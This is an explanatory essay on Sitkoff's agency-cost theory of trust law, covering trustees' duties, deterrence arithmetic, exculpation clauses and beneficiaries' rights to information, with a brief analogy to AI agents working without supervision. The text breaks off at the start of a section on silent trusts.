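# The agency-cost theory of trust law, and how trustees and AI agents can be monitored after their principal is gone

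## What a trust is and what an agency cost is

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person hands property to another to manage for somebody else's benefit. The settlor creates the trust, puts property into it and writes its terms. The trustee, who may be a relative, a lawyer or a bank, holds and manages the property for the beneficiaries. Families in English-speaking countries use trusts to make gifts that run over many years. Lawyers call these trusts donative, to distinguish them from the commercial trusts that businesses use in finance.

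The terms of a trust can bind the trustee for decades after the settlor has died. This is much of the appeal for settlors, but it also means they are no longer there to check whether the trustee follows their instructions. In *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (2004), the American law professor Robert Sitkoff analyzed this problem with tools that economists had developed to study companies. He asked whether the trustee will stay loyal to the settlor's original wishes and whether she will manage the property well for the beneficiaries, and he interpreted the traditional rules of trust law as ways to limit the risk of either failure. A similar problem arises when an AI agent, a software system that takes actions over time under general instructions, keeps working after the people who wrote the instructions have stopped supervising it. Sitkoff was writing about families and their trustees,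 so any lesson for software is an inference from his theory.

### One family trust

Suppose a man, S, transfers shares and bonds worth $1 million to a trustee, T. After S dies, T must pay the income (the dividends and interest) to S's widow, B1, for life, and then give the capital to S's child, B2. The letters and the split between income and capital come from Sitkoff; the child and the sum are added for illustration.

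S could have left the money to his widow outright, but perhaps he doubts that she wants to run a portfolio, or he wants to be sure that something remains for the child. The trust lets him give two people a stake in the same property at different times while a third person manages it.

T becomes the legal owner. The account is in her name and she can sell shares to a stranger, but she may not spend the proceeds on herself, because the benefit of the property belongs to B1 and B2. Because of this split between title and benefit, T's personal creditors cannot take the portfolio if she goes bankrupt. S and T could hardly have arranged that protection by private agreement, since they would have needed the consent of everyone to whom T might ever owe money. The trusteeship is also in effect an office. If T resigns or dies, a successor takes over and is bound by the contracts T made as trustee.

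However, a trustee who holds title must also owe some duty. If S had written that T could do as she pleased with the money and answer to nobody, he would have come close to giving it to her. In a 2002 decision that Sitkoff quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court described a trust with no binding obligation on the trustee as "a trust in name only".

Lawyers have argued for more than a century over whether trusts belong to the law of property or the law of contract. The legal historian John Langbein argued for contract, on the view that S and T make a deal about how T will manage and distribute the assets, with B1 and B2 as its third-party beneficiaries. Sitkoff accepted this for relations inside the trust and kept property law for relations with outsiders such as creditors. The inside relations are an awkward fit for contract because B1 and B2 never bargained over anything. Sitkoff replied that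 the contract is only a model, and that the economics of delegation describes the beneficiaries' position whether or not they consented to it. That seems right for his purposes, since B1 can lose money through T's carelessness without having signed anything.

### While the settlor can still change his mind

S may keep the power to cancel or rewrite the trust. The trust is then revocable until he gives up that power or dies, after which it is irrevocable.

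While S can revoke the trust, he is still close to being the owner, because he can take the money back if T displeases him. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute of 2000 that most American states have enacted with local changes, has a policy of treating the revocable trust as "the functional equivalent of a will" (McCouch, 2018). The people named in a will have no claim on the property while the person who made it is alive, and B1 and B2 are in much the same position while S is alive. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Settlor's powers; powers of withdrawal*, the state's enactment of the relevant section, T owes her duties to S alone while the trust is revocable and S has the mental capacity to revoke it. Under the Utah Code's *Settlor's powers* (2025), T may even follow a direction from S that contradicts the written terms.

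State statutes differ on T's duties when S loses capacity before he dies. In Massachusetts and Utah, T's exclusive duty to S lasts only while he has capacity. The Maine Legislature's *Settlor's powers; powers of withdrawal* contains no such condition in its main rule. Read literally, it leaves T owing her duties exclusively to S even though he may no longer understand an account, let alone object to one. McCouch reports that the model provision has proved controversial, and the difference between the states shows how much the rule relies on S being able to look after his own interests.

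Suppose from now on that S has died and the trust is irrevocable.

### From land to portfolios

How much S's absence matters depends on how much he left T to decide. Early trustees had rather little to decide, because the trust began as a way to convey land and keep it in the family, and the trustee mainly held the title until it was time to pass it on. The modern family trust is largely a way to keep investment capital under continuing management. Sitkoff, following Langbein, traces this change to three causes: owners became freer to leave property as they wished, the feudal restrictions on transferring land fell away, and wealth moved from land into financial assets.

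Sitkoff repeated the claim that professionals do more of that managing than they used to, but he conceded that several readers of his drafts had questioned the evidence. He left it to later researchers to measure how much more they do, if any. The argument does not depend on the claim, because an uncle who is trustee of a brokerage account faces the same decisions as a bank.

Those decisions are ongoing, because someone must keep choosing whether to hold or sell each share, whereas a field can be left alone for fifty years. The beneficiaries also disagree about what to hold, since B1 wants high dividends and B2 wants the capital to grow. S could not have settled the matter in advance, because he could not know which shares would be right years after his death. Under the modern default rules, T builds a diversified portfolio based on its overall risk and its total return, which counts income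 and growth together. She needs wide powers to do that, and the law now restrains her less by limiting her powers than by imposing duties on how she uses them.

### Hidden action

Wide discretion would be less dangerous if B1 could see how T used it. Suppose the portfolio loses 15% in a year. T may have neglected it, or she may have worked hard in a falling market, and the account shows the same loss either way. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal bears the consequences but sees only the result, not the agent's effort, and so cannot tell shirking from bad luck. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, gives the example of a house that fails to sell at the price the owner wants. The estate agent may have made too little effort, the owner may have asked too much, or the market may have slumped, and the owner can seldom find out which.

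*Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) sets out the standard economic model of agency as a sequence of moves. The principal offers the agent a take-it-or-leave-it contract. If the agent accepts, he chooses how hard to work, and the principal does not observe the choice. Both sides then see the outcome, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the principal pays whatever the contract provides for that outcome. The contract cannot base pay on effort, because nobody could verify it afterwards.

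Some invented numbers show how little a single outcome reveals. Say that a diligent trustee has a bad year three times in ten and a lazy one five times in ten, and that B1 starts with even odds on which kind T is. After one bad year the probability that T is lazy is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.625.

B1's suspicion has risen from 50% to about 63%, which is too weak a basis for a lawsuit. A good year would have lowered it to about 42%. She could learn more from a long run of results, but by the time she could be confident, she would have borne the losses of all those years. Sitkoff notes that this problem disappears only when effort and outcome are perfectly correlated. Investing is about as far from that as any job a family is likely to delegate.

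A related problem, which economists call adverse selection or hidden information, arises when the agent knows something the principal does not, such as how skilled the agent is. S faced this problem when he chose T, while the problem of hidden action begins once she has taken the job.

### What the problem costs

The usual way of adding up the damage comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. Michael Jensen and William Meckling wanted to explain why a manager who shares ownership of a company with outside investors runs it differently from a sole owner. They opened with Adam Smith's complaint of 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, do not watch over it as partners watch over their own. An agency relationship, on their definition, is a contract under which one or more persons (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service that involves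 delegating some decision-making authority. Its cost is a sum:

agency costs = monitoring expenditures by the principal + bonding expenditures by the agent + residual loss.

Jensen and Meckling counted budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, along with observation. Monitoring costs therefore include any fee B1 pays an accountant to go through T's reports, and what S paid a lawyer to draft restrictions on T. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee her own good conduct, for instance on an insurance policy that compensates the family if she steals. The residual loss is the dollar amount the principal still loses, after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

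Because agency cost is a sum, eliminating one part of it can raise the total. An accountant who charges $3,000 a year to prevent $2,000 in losses from neglect leaves the family $1,000 worse off. The best available arrangement will therefore usually tolerate some shirking, so a trustee's shirking is not by itself evidence that the family chose badly or that the law is flawed.

Sitkoff explains the residual loss with an example borrowed from the corporate-law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel. An estate agent sells a house for a 5% commission, and the owner cannot monitor his daily work. The agent could raise the price by $100 with $10 worth of extra effort, but he does not, because his commission would rise by only $5. He would make the effort if he owned the house and kept the full $100.

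Sitkoff counts the lost $100 as residual loss, but that figure is the gross increase in price. The owner would have kept $95 of it after commission, and that is her loss under a literal reading of Jensen and Meckling's definition, which covers only the principal's welfare. The agent came out $5 ahead, because he avoided $10 of effort and gave up a $5 commission. Together they are $90 worse off than they could have been, which is the $100 price increase less the $10 of effort.

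To generalise the example, let the agent's share be *s*, the cost of extra effort *c*, and the gain from it *g*. The effort is worth making whenever *g* > *c*, but the agent makes it only when *sg* > *c*. At a 5% commission, the gain must be more than twenty times the cost. Sitkoff points out that a 15% commission would have solved the problem in this case, since the agent would collect $15 for effort that cost him $10. But he still would not make an effort that returned only five times its cost. His incentive fully matches the client's only when *s* is 1, which amounts to selling him the house. Few estate agents could carry the risk of buying every client's home. Even if they could, Sitkoff adds in the 2014 chapter, the clients would still depend on the agent's honesty in setting the price.

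T's incentives are likely to be weaker than the estate agent's. If she charges 1% of the assets each year, an extra $100 in the portfolio earns her $1 in the first year. Selling her the whole portfolio would let her keep the full gain from managing it well, but it would defeat S's purpose in choosing a managed trust over an outright transfer.

The 2014 chapter explains why two other remedies are not enough. The first is for S to give T almost no discretion. S could not have foreseen every contingency, it would have been impractical to write instructions for each one he did foresee, and a trustee with no discretion cannot respond when conditions change. The second is for the beneficiaries to watch T more closely. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the work themselves, which also makes them poor judges of how well she does it.

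Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber raise a more basic objection to the standard model, in which an agent works only as hard as the pay contract induces him to. Many agents earn a fixed wage and do the job anyway. They argue that legal duties, social norms and market standards supply incentives from outside the contract. When they add to the model a legal duty, and a rule that the agent compensates the principal for any breach that is discovered, the agent chooses the efficient level of effort and hidden action no longer causes a loss. The commission example therefore exaggerates the danger wherever such duties work. But this result depends largely on breaches being discovered, which is less likely in a family trust because S, who knew best what he wanted, is dead, and B1 may not be able to read a portfolio report.

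### Agents in law and agents in economics

The word "agent" has a narrower meaning for lawyers than for economists. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber quote the American Law Institute's definition, under which a legal agency arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf "and subject to the principal's control". Economists don't require control. They call a person an agent if that person makes discretionary decisions that affect someone else's welfare and are hard for others to observe.

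The estate agent fits both the legal and the economic definition of an agent. His client can phone to ask what he has done, tell him to lower the price, or dismiss him. T fits only the economic definition. B1 depends on T's decisions but ordinarily has no right to direct them, and S gave directions only once, in writing. Sitkoff draws this contrast in a footnote. Legal agency requires a principal who continues to exist, so the agent can ask what an instruction meant and the principal can check what the agent did. Suppose S wrote that T should keep B1 "in comfort", and B1 now needs expensive nursing that would use up some of the child's capital. An estate agent given such a vague instruction would phone his client, but T has only the document and what she can infer about S.

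The durable power of attorney lies between the two. It is a document in which one person authorises another to act for her, even after she loses the capacity to make her own decisions. Suppose a mother signs one in favour of her son and later develops dementia. He is legally her agent, but she can no longer explain what she wanted or notice what he does with her bank account. Sitkoff remarks that this lack of monitoring is a recognised cause for concern. The son still owes her fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, drawing on the agency-law scholar Deborah DeMott, observe that he may not make gifts of her property to himself without authority, even if the document never mentions fiduciary duties and he expects no pay. His authority ends when his mother dies, whereas T's most important work for S may begin only at S's death and could last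 for the rest of his widow's life.

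## Fiduciary duties as a substitute for supervision

With S dead and B1 unable to judge what T is doing, trust law has two ways to protect the family. It can give T so little power that she cannot do much harm, or give her wide power and let a court examine how she used it. Older trusts relied mainly on limiting the trustee's powers, while modern ones rely on fiduciary duties.

Limiting trustees' powers worked tolerably well for land. A trustee with no power to sell or mortgage a family farm could not easily squander it, and she only had to hold it until it was time to hand it over. The same restriction would severely hamper the management of S's portfolio. If a bidder offered a high price for one of the companies in it and gave shareholders three weeks to accept, a trustee without a power of sale would have to ask a court for permission, and the offer might lapse before the judge heard the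 case. With modern powers, T can accept the same day.

In exchange, she has to answer for the decision later. In his 2014 chapter, Sitkoff describes a strategy that lets the agent act in the moment and the principal scrutinize the act afterwards, so that the threat of liability induces the agent to act well from the start. He quotes the *Restatement of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, for the principle that a trustee presumptively has comprehensive powers but holds all of them subject to her duties. T's power to sell shares therefore does not permit her to sell them to her brother at half price.

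This saves S much drafting. Suppose a lawyer would charge $500 to write a clause for an unusual kind of takeover bid, the chance of such a bid is one in a thousand, and a bad response would cost the family $100,000. The clause would save only $100 on average, so S should leave it out. But there may be thousands of such contingencies, and together they matter even though no single one justifies a clause. Fiduciary duties cover them all, because if one occurs, the court asks what S and T would have agreed to had they thought of it. Sitkoff calls this completing the contract after the fact.

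Under general duties, T cannot always predict what a judge will think reasonable, and each dispute takes longer to decide. Courts and legislatures have therefore added specific rules for recurring problems. T must keep trust money out of her own account, label trust property as such and maintain adequate records. If she mixes the funds, B1 can prove a breach without arguing about what a reasonable trustee would have done. Specific rules alone would encourage T to look for gaps, but the general duties still apply to misconduct that no specific rule prohibits.

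### Loyalty

The duty of loyalty requires T to manage the trust solely in the interest of the beneficiaries. Suppose the portfolio includes shares in a private company, which have no market price. T buys them from the trust for $200,000, and an appraiser confirms that the price is fair. A month later she resells them for $250,000 to a buyer she has found.

T has broken the duty even if the price was fair. According to a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, the no-further-inquiry rule requires B1 to prove only that T dealt with herself and that the terms of the trust did not authorize it. T's good faith and the appraiser's report are irrelevant. B1 may cancel the sale or let it stand, but T has no such choice.

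Midpage's summary of *Kleeberg v. Eber*, a dispute under New York law, illustrates how severe the no-further-inquiry rule is. A trustee who was also a company officer arranged to receive more than $5.4 million personally in consulting and non-compete payments. His side argued that he had disclosed the payments and that they were fair compensation. The court treated the agreement as self-dealing, held it void under the rule, and awarded all the proceeds to the company with interest.

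T could have bought the shares lawfully if S had authorized the purchase in the terms of the trust, the beneficiaries had consented to it after full disclosure, or a court had approved it in advance.

The remedy is also unusual, because the beneficiaries may claim T's $50,000 profit even though the trust received a fair price and lost nothing. Sitkoff explains this as a way to make her disclose the opportunity. Since she cannot legally keep a secret gain, she does better to tell the family about the buyer beforehand and bargain for a share of the profit.

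### The arithmetic of deterrence

T does keep the profit if nobody finds out. Let *g* be her gain from self-dealing and *p* the probability that the beneficiaries discover the deal and win in court. If losing means only that she returns the gain, she can expect to make

(1 − *p*)*g*.

With *g* at $50,000 and *p* at 0.25, the expected profit is $37,500. It is positive whenever *p* is less than 1, so an order to return the gain will not deter a purely selfish trustee unless detection is certain, and even then she would lose nothing by trying.

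Now let *F* be an additional sanction that T suffers only if she loses the case. It might consist of punitive damages, forfeited fees, or the income she gives up when a court removes her from office. Self-dealing stops paying when

*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*/*p*.

For T the threshold is $37,500 / 0.25 = $150,000. With the returned profit, she would pay $200,000 in total, four times her gain, because the family catches her one time in four. Courts are now willing to award punitive damages against fiduciaries who hide their profits, and Sitkoff sees this as a move towards sanctions that deter properly. The court in *Kleeberg v. Eber* also awarded punitive damages, though against a different defendant.

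Large sanctions are limited because T may not have $200,000, and a judge may hesitate to ruin a trustee who paid a fair price. The law can reach the same result by raising *p*. *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991), by Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman, bases its account of loyalty on this idea. A fiduciary's disloyalty is hard to detect and prove, so courts infer it from appearances, and the strictness of the rule makes up for the low chance of catching her.

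*p* is the chance that B1 discovers the sale multiplied by the chance that she then proves her case. Suppose she has an even chance of discovering the sale and, if she does, an even chance of proving that the price was unfair. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as before. If she has to prove only that T was the buyer, the sale records will usually be enough, and *p* rises to about 0.5. The sanction needed to deter T falls from $150,000 to $50,000. These odds are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. When courts refuse to hear evidence about fairness, a sale that B1 discovers is more likely to lead to a sanction.

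### Should a fair deal be a defence?

The drawback of this strictness is that courts also strike down deals that did the family no harm. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, proposed letting T defend herself by proving that she entered the transaction prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest. A court would still presume against her unless she proved this.

Part of his argument is historical. English and American courts settled on the strict rule about two centuries ago, when the equity courts that heard trust cases were so poor at establishing facts that it made sense to have a rule that didn't require them to. An Ohio court explained in 1875 that judges invalidate such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". Courts have since acquired effective procedures for finding facts. Trustees also keep better records and must disclose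 more, so a trustee with a conflict of interest can't hide wrongdoing as easily. In the arithmetic above, these changes have raised *p*, so the law has less need of a strict rule to raise it.

Langbein also thinks the rule rests on a misunderstanding of conflicts of interest, which are everywhere and often harmless. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown will profit from fitting it, but patients do not want the law to forbid dentists from treating the decay they diagnose. Some conflicted deals are good for the beneficiaries. If the trustee would pay $220,000 for shares that nobody else will buy for more than $200,000, prohibiting the sale costs the beneficiaries $20,000 unless someone authorizes it. Legislatures have already made many exceptions, such as letting a bank trustee deposit trust money in its own commercial division. And when a trustee asks for approval in advance, the court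 considers whether the deal is in the beneficiaries' best interest, which is the test Langbein proposes.

In *Trusting Trustees* (2005), the trusts scholar Melanie Leslie replied that his proposal would destroy the duty of loyalty as a moral norm and lead more trustees to take advantage of their position, at least at the margins. Her argument relies partly on the duty's clarity. T is in breach if she buys trust property, and S need not imagine and prohibit every way a trustee might profit from her position.

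Langbein had pointed out that company law once had the same strict rule and abandoned it. Leslie argues that the comparison fails because shareholders have protections that B1 lacks. They can sell their shares, and the share price and large institutional investors put pressure on directors. B1 cannot leave the trust and may depend on it for her living. She may also have little financial expertise, and other beneficiaries may be children.

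Leslie adds that most people do not calculate the expected value of a theft. She takes this point from the corporate-law scholar Melvin Eisenberg, who quoted the economist Kaushik Basu's explanation that passengers on a crowded bus leave one another's wallets alone because they regard stealing as something one simply does not do. But this norm can collapse if enough people believe that others ignore it. A trustee who hears that her colleagues routinely profit from their trusts may start to make the calculation described in the previous section.

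These claims are hard to test because a deal that the strict rule deters never appears in the law reports, whether it would have helped the family or harmed it. Under Langbein's proposal, T would carry the burden of proof, but B1 would still have to pay an expert to answer T's appraiser, and some beneficiaries would give up or settle for little. For a single purchase like T's, the strict rule seems better. If she has the best offer, she can show that to the family or a court before the sale, and asking costs little compared with the amount at stake. Langbein's case is stronger for the routine business of a bank, which cannot go to court every time it places cash on deposit.

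Lawmakers have moved partway towards his position. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as quoted on JD Supra, protects an agent who acts with care for the principal's best interest from liability "solely because the agent also benefits". A son who manages his mother's bank account under such a power therefore has a defence that T lacks. In New Zealand, the Trusts Act 2019 treats the ban on self-benefit as a default duty, which the terms of a trust can remove, according to the barrister Anthony Grant's note *The duty of a trustee not to self benefit* (2023). Leslie, by contrast, would prefer to prohibit all self-dealing on the boards of nonprofit organizations, according to a review on Jotwell. Failing that, she would make approval so troublesome that most boards would not bother to seek it.

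### Prudence

An honest trustee can still lose the family's money through neglect. The duty of care, which trust lawyers call prudence, requires T to act as a reasonable person would in similar circumstances. She cannot excuse herself by saying she did her best. If S chose her for her professional skills, a court will compare her with someone who has those skills.

Company directors owe a duty of care too, but American courts soften it with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were informed and acted in good faith when they made a decision. A shareholder must show gross negligence to overcome the presumption. The Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), and the state's legislature soon allowed companies to limit their directors' liability for careless decisions.

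Courts never developed a business judgment rule for trustees, and Leslie thinks they were right. Her first reason is that market pressure on trustees is weak. When managers run a company badly, its share price falls and they may lose their jobs. When T neglects S's portfolio, there is no share price to fall, and B1 cannot warn T's other clients because she does not know who they are.

Shareholders and trust beneficiaries also differ in their attitudes to risk. An investor with equal stakes in fifty companies loses 2% of her money if one of them fails, so she may want each company to take risks when the odds are good. B1, however, may live on a single trust. Leslie cites Sitkoff's argument that trust beneficiaries are averse to risk because they cannot easily diversify, which makes a stricter duty appropriate.

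Judges are also better at reviewing trustees than at reviewing directors. Directors often decide quickly, in a group, using industry knowledge that a court cannot easily reconstruct. T usually has time to think, works alone or with one colleague, and has the terms of the trust to guide her. B1 is unlikely to sue on a whim. A shareholder with a tiny stake can start a lawsuit that other people mostly pay for, but if B1 sues and loses, the trust pays the legal expenses and she bears much of the cost herself. That cost will presumably discourage some good claims too.

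A court that applies this duty looks mainly at how T reached her decision. In *Matter of Hyde*, a New York case discussed by Wilmington Trust (2024), three trusts held large amounts of stock in one private company, Finch Pruyn, and suffered losses. The beneficiaries sued the trustees for failing to diversify, but the Surrogate's Court dismissed the suit. Wilmington Trust, a trust company with an interest in the matter, concludes that not diversifying can be reasonable if the trustee has carefully considered the circumstances.

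The focus on process partly solves the problem of hidden action. B1 can infer little about T's effort from a 15% loss, but a lot from a file with no valuation, no correspondence and no sign that T ever reviewed the investment.

### Impartiality between income and capital

T owes her duties to two beneficiaries who want different things. Without another rule, she could defend almost any portfolio by pointing to whichever beneficiary it suited. The duty of impartiality requires her to give due regard to both beneficiaries' interests. Sitkoff treats it as an application of the duties of loyalty and prudence to trusts whose beneficiaries' interests differ.

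Since B1 receives only the income and B2 the capital, T's choice of investments also determines how much each of them gets. Suppose bonds pay 5% interest and never grow, while a portfolio of shares pays 2% in dividends and grows by 5% a year. The bonds would give B1 $50,000 a year and leave B2 with $1 million. The shares earn more in total but would give B1 only $20,000 in the first year. If T wants to keep B1's income at $50,000, she has to buy the bonds and give up two percentage points of return every year.

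Many American states now let a trustee separate the two decisions. T can buy the shares for their total return of 7% and transfer part of the growth to B1. If T pays B1 5% of the trust's value each year, B1's income starts at the same $50,000 and rises as the trust grows by the remaining 2% a year. After twenty years B2 would receive about $1.49 million. The comparison ignores inflation and the greater risk of shares, but it shows why a trustee who manages the whole fund well can often do better for both beneficiaries.

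Impartiality does not require equal treatment. If S wrote that his widow's comfort should come first, T must follow that instruction even at the child's expense. In the 2004 article, Sitkoff regards S as T's primary principal, and he wants the law to reduce the beneficiaries' agency costs only as far as S's instructions allow.

### Discretion that S called "absolute"

Even if S gave T "absolute discretion" to pay B1 extra sums out of the capital, a court can still review how T uses it. Section 814 of the Uniform Trust Code requires T to exercise any discretion, however broad, in good faith and in accordance with the purposes of the trust and the interests of the beneficiaries. This applies even when the terms use a word such as "absolute" or "uncontrolled".

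The judge does not simply substitute her own decision for T's. Suppose B1 asks for $60,000 to pay for nursing. If T reads the medical report, considers what B2 is likely to need and offers $40,000, the judge will probably leave the decision alone, even if she would have paid the full amount. She will probably intervene if T never opened B1's letter or refused because B1 had once insulted her. The word "absolute" gives T a wider range of acceptable decisions, but T still has to consider the request.

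*McNeil v. McNeil*, the 2002 Delaware case about a trust "in name only", involved a stronger attempt to prevent judicial review. The trust's terms stated that the trustees' decisions were "not subject to review by any court", but Sitkoff recounts that the court reviewed them anyway.

### How much protection can S give away?

It is not obvious why the court should have done so. S owned the money, so one might think he was entitled to a trustee who answered to nobody, if he wanted one. Many scholars, including Langbein, regard fiduciary duties as default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Easterbrook and Fischel went further and claimed that parties can change every rule of trust law by contract. Sitkoff accepts that most of the duties are defaults, but disagrees that every rule can be changed.

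Section 105 of the Uniform Trust Code takes the middle position. S may override most of the Code, but he cannot excuse T from acting honestly and in keeping with the trust's purposes, and he must set the trust up to benefit its beneficiaries. Under Section 1008, an exculpation clause, which excuses a trustee from liability for breach, cannot protect T if she acts in bad faith or with reckless indifference to the beneficiaries. If she drafted the clause, she must also prove that it is fair and that she adequately communicated it to S.

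English law also has a small mandatory core. In *Armitage v. Nurse* (1997), Lord Justice Millett wrote of "an irreducible core of obligations" that beneficiaries must be able to enforce for a trust to exist. Yet his court upheld a clause that excused the trustees from everything short of actual fraud, so they would not be liable even for gross negligence.

Sitkoff gives two reasons for having a mandatory core of fiduciary duties. Almost no settlor who understood the terms would agree to let a trustee act in bad faith, so a clause allowing it is probably a mistake or the result of a trick. The core also helps outsiders distinguish a trust from an outright gift.

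Leslie argues that the same concern about uninformed settlors should make courts suspicious of much milder clauses. A professional trustee knows what it means to excuse ordinary negligence, but S may think the clause covers only a risky investment they discussed. New York's probate judges, called surrogates, complained of this in the 1930s. Surrogate Wingate wrote to the governor that exculpation clauses appeared almost daily in wills naming corporate trustees, and that the average client neither noticed nor understood them. He also suspected that many of the lawyers who drafted the wills hoped for work from the trust companies. In 1936 the state prohibited clauses that excuse negligence in trusts created by will. The statute does not cover a trust like S's, which he set up during his lifetime.

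Her second argument is that waivers can harm other families. Lawyers can use "the duty of care" as shorthand because courts have applied it in many cases and its meaning is fairly settled. If most trustees obtained waivers, fewer cases would test the duty, its meaning would become less certain, and even a settlor who wanted the full protection would have to pay someone to spell it out.

She would therefore enforce narrow waivers and resist broad ones. If S insists that T keep the shares of the family company, T can reasonably ask for immunity if those shares fall. An uncle with no financial training may refuse to serve without wider protection, and S can knowingly grant it. A bank that wants general immunity could offer S two prices, one with the clause and one without it, so that S can see what he is giving up.

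Leslie objects most strongly to the official comment on section 1008, under which the trustee meets its burden if S had his own lawyer, even if that lawyer used the trustee's form and never mentioned the clause to him. By the time anyone sues, S will probably be dead and unable to say what he understood. She also doubts that American courts have enforced these clauses as readily as they say they do. In many of the cases she reviewed, judges read the clause narrowly and held the negligent trustee liable. In *McNeil*, for example, the court read the clause to excuse ordinary negligence but not a failure to inform the beneficiaries or treat them impartially.

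The history of trustees' powers is another reason to be wary of broad clauses. S could safely give T control of the whole portfolio because a court would review what she did with it. If he also excuses her negligence, B1 loses much of that protection and no longer has the older protection of limited powers. Hofri-Winogradow's *The Stripping of the Trust* describes a general trend of this kind, in which rules that had made negligent trustees liable and protected vulnerable beneficiaries were removed from trust law over two decades.

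### Caution, and harm that no court can verify

Heavier liability is not always better for the family. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $50,000. On average it gains $40,000, and a trust worth $1 million could bear the loss. T's annual fee of 1% gives her an expected $400 from the investment in its first year. If it fails, however, there may be a 5% chance that a court imposes a surcharge, an order to make good the loss from her own pocket. Her expected liability is

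0.4 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $1,000,

so she turns the investment down. B1 and B2 lose $40,000 on average and will probably never hear of it.

Jeffrey Gordon, in *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, asked how the prudent man rule came to discourage investments that prudent investors regularly make. Courts had judged each holding separately, so a trustee could be liable for one bad share in a successful portfolio. Under the modern rule, courts assess the portfolio as a whole, which should make trustees less timid. Researchers have studied how trustees' investments changed after states adopted this rule.

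Other failures leave no evidence that a judge could use. S told T to keep B1 "in comfort", but each time B1 asks for money, T might pay a little less than S would have wanted, because B2 complains about every withdrawal and B1 does not complain. T writes a careful note on each request, so her file looks the same as that of a trustee who thought hard about S's wishes, and she has taken no money for herself. S would have noticed the difference, but a judge who never met him can only ask whether the payments were reasonable.

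Even when a judge could detect the breach, B1 must first learn enough about T's conduct to bring a claim.

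## Who can see what the trustee does, and who can sue

The rule against self-dealing makes B1's case easy to prove once she knows that T bought the shares, but it does not help her find out. Suppose that proof is almost certain, so that *p*, the probability that the family discovers the deal and wins in court, depends almost entirely on discovery. With a gain of $50,000 and an even chance of discovery, a further sanction of $50,000 was enough to deter T. If T had to send B1 a list of her transactions and the chance rose to 80%, a sanction of $12,500 would be enough. If B1 had never heard of the trust and the chance fell to 5%, the sanction would have to be $950,000, which a court seems very unlikely to impose.

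Strict duties therefore achieve little unless T also has to disclose what she does and somebody who learns of a breach has standing (the legal right to sue).

### What T must report

Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code requires T to keep the qualified beneficiaries reasonably informed about how she is running the trust and the facts they need to protect their interests. Qualified beneficiaries are, roughly, the people who can receive payments now and those who would be next in line if the trust or the current interests ended today. B1 and B2 both qualify. A grandchild who would take the capital only if B2 died first is not a qualified beneficiary, so T owes him information only if he asks for it.

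The Code also requires T to tell B1 and B2 within sixty days of S's death that the trust exists. She must give them her name and contact details within sixty days of taking office, and tell them if she changes how she charges. At least once a year she must send B1 a report of the trust's property, with market values where feasible, and its debts, receipts and spending, including the source and amount of her own pay. B2, who receives nothing from the trust yet, gets the report only on request. The drafters wrote "report" instead of "accounting" so that T would not have to follow a formal layout.

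B1 can also ask for a copy of the whole trust document. The drafters considered letting T hand over only the provisions material to the beneficiary, which would have let a dishonest trustee leave out the clause she was breaking. They rejected the idea because T and B1 might disagree about what was material.

An annual report may arrive too late for B1 to stop a bad sale. If T sells land cheaply to a buyer who acts in good faith, the buyer keeps the land and B1 can claim only against T. Trustees may therefore have to give notice before they sell property that is hard to value or replace. In *Allard v. Pacific National Bank* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court held that a bank should have told the beneficiaries before it sold the trust's only asset, a piece of land in downtown Seattle.

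Reports expose disloyalty better than neglect, because the accounts show a purchase by the trustee but not a failure to think about the portfolio. Tritt (2011), in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, imagines a lazy trustee who put $1,000 into gold in 2000, at $270 an ounce, and never reconsidered. By the time Tritt wrote, gold cost more than $1,300 an ounce and the fund had grown nearly fivefold. Nobody who received that trustee's reports would have called a lawyer. Tritt expects that, in practice, trustees will be liable only when the beneficiaries perceive a loss, whether or not the trustee shirked. If so, a trustee who loses money through bad luck is more likely to be sued than a lazy one in a rising market.

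### How a report starts the clock

Section 1005 of the Code gives T her own reason to report fully, because B1 has only one year to sue after T sends her a report that adequately discloses a potential claim and states the time limit. If T never sends such a report, B1 has five years from the date T leaves office, B1's interest ends or the trust ends, whichever happens first.

Suppose T sells some shares for too little in June 2027. If her report of January 2028 describes the sale properly, B1 must sue by January 2029. If the report omits it and T serves until 2045, B1 can sue until 2050. T can thus remove up to twenty-one years of possible liability by adding one paragraph to her report. In Jensen and Meckling's terms this is a form of bonding, since T can guarantee her good conduct by showing the family what she did. In some states, the time limit for suing used to start only when the trustee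 filed a final report. The drafters rejected that rule. Under it, T could have faced claims about decisions that nobody remembered, and she would presumably have charged for the risk.

A report is adequate if it contains enough for B1 to know of the claim or to realise that she should look into it. An entry that reads "4,000 shares sold, $200,000" probably would not reveal that T was the buyer. Vague unease does not oblige B1 to investigate.

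The one-year limit is hard on a beneficiary who cannot follow the accounts, because it runs whether or not she understands them. It also makes hidden action harder to remedy. By the time a long run of results has made B1 confident that T is lazy, she may have lost her claims for the early years, if the reports for those years disclosed enough to start the limit running.

A beneficiary may tell the trustee to stop sending reports, and may later change her mind. In the meantime, the trustee remains liable for anything the missing reports would have disclosed, so the trustee gains little by persuading her to decline them.

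### Silent trusts

Some settlors create what lawyers call a silent trust because they do not want their beneficiaries to know about the money. For example, S may fear that B2 will drop out of university after learning of a million dollars, and so instruct T to tell B2 nothing before age thirty-five.

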